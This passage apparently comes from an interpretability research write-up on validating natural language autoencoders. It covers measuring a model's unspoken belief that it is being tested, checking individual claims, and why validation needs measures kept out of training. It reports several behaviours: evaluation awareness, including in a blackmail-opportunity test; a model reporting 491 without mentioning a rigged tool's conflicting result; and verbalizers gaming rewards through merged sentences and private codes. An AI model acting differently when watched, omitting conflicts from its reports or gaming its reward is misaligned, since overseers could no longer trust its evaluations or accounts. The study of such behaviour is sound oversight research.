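The grader matched people on the 22 reports used to tune it, but that doesn't establish how accurate it is on new ones. Even if it had matched people on 22 new reports, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The win rate without NLAs was under 3%, which suggests that false wins were rare among reports written without them, but the grader could make different mistakes on reports that quote NLA explanations.

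### Evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the answer

Researchers knew the target's secret in the auditing game, but nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and looked for matching changes in the NLA explanations of Opus 4.6's activations. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the explanations.

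They used three manipulations:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The measured rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. It was under 1% on conversations from claude.ai.
- They added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. They had found this direction by comparing a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing with a similar prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
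- They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were within noise.

To check the grader, two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with it on 97%. This agreement doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, because a transcript is flagged if the grader flags any one of its 50 explanations. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of transcripts with no awareness. The grader flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations, which is better evidence that false alarms were rare. In a second control, it flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

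The three results fit the claim that NLAs can detect an unspoken suspicion, but they don't rule out text inversion. The text of a test prompt often shows that it is a test, so a verbalizer could recover part of that text and recognise the format without drawing on any suspicion in the model. One explanation that the grader counted as aware included the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format". Making a prompt more realistic would remove such clues from the text as well as weaken any suspicion the model had.

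Text inversion is less likely to explain the result of the second manipulation, because the prompts stayed the same. But the researchers had put a signal about testing directly into the activations. The result shows that the explanations respond to that signal, but not that an unmodified model contains the same signal as a belief.

NLAs can also miss a model's awareness that it might be in a test. In an evaluation where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the rate of awareness measured with NLAs was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Random sampling explains part of this gap, since the 50 sampled tokens cover little of a long response. However, even explanations of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

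Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measurement only to compare conditions. The rate depends on how many tokens are sampled, and a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

### Checking a single claim

An overseer often needs to know whether to believe a single sentence in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text to find out which claims deserve more trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged whether the text supported them. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

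Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. Broad claims are also easier to guess correctly, which partly explains their accuracy.

Claims that recurred in the explanations of a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. But these ten explanations aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share information and the same verbalizer may repeat a stock phrase or mistake each time. Agreement among several samples from one activation has a similar limitation.

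Reconstruction error was a weak check on whether a particular claim was true, because the difference in error between deleting a true claim and deleting a false one was too noisy. False claims also helped reconstruction more when they were related to the text.

All three checks used claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. It is unknown whether the checks work as well for claims about the model's reasoning, but an auditor can turn such a claim into a prediction and test it by another method.

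In one transcript, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace the internal features that influence an output, supported this account.

In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanations and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is evidence that the explanations captured something that influenced the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate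 through the public API.

### Why validation needs a different measure

Testing a selected checkpoint on new items removes the luck from its score, but not any bias in the measure. If a judge favours long explanations, it will also favour them on new items, so a checkpoint chosen by that judge will keep its unfair advantage. Training on a measure makes this worse, because the explainer can learn to exploit the measure's faults.

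Dingeto saw this happen after rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims found no clear improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

An NLA's FVE has the same limitation, because NLA training rewards reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

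In Dingeto's experiments with artificial stories, all five standard training runs developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on these codes much less but still relied on true claims. Replacing the reconstructor can therefore expose private codes, but this check would miss a false wording that both reconstructors could use.

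Validation should therefore use a measure that played no part in training or selection. If training rewarded reconstruction, validation can use questions with known answers and experiments on the target model. If a language-model judge chose the checkpoint, people should grade a sample of the final explanations without knowing which checkpoint produced them. Bauer and colleagues recommend reading the outputs of every new oracle checkpoint as well as running benchmarks.

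Even several independent measures can only make an interpretation more plausible when nobody can check the beliefs it describes. The measures may all share an assumption, for example that a more realistic prompt makes a model less suspicious.

A final test is also independent only the first time it is used. If the developer sees a poor result, changes the explainer and runs the same test again, the test has become part of selection, and the new version needs a different final test.
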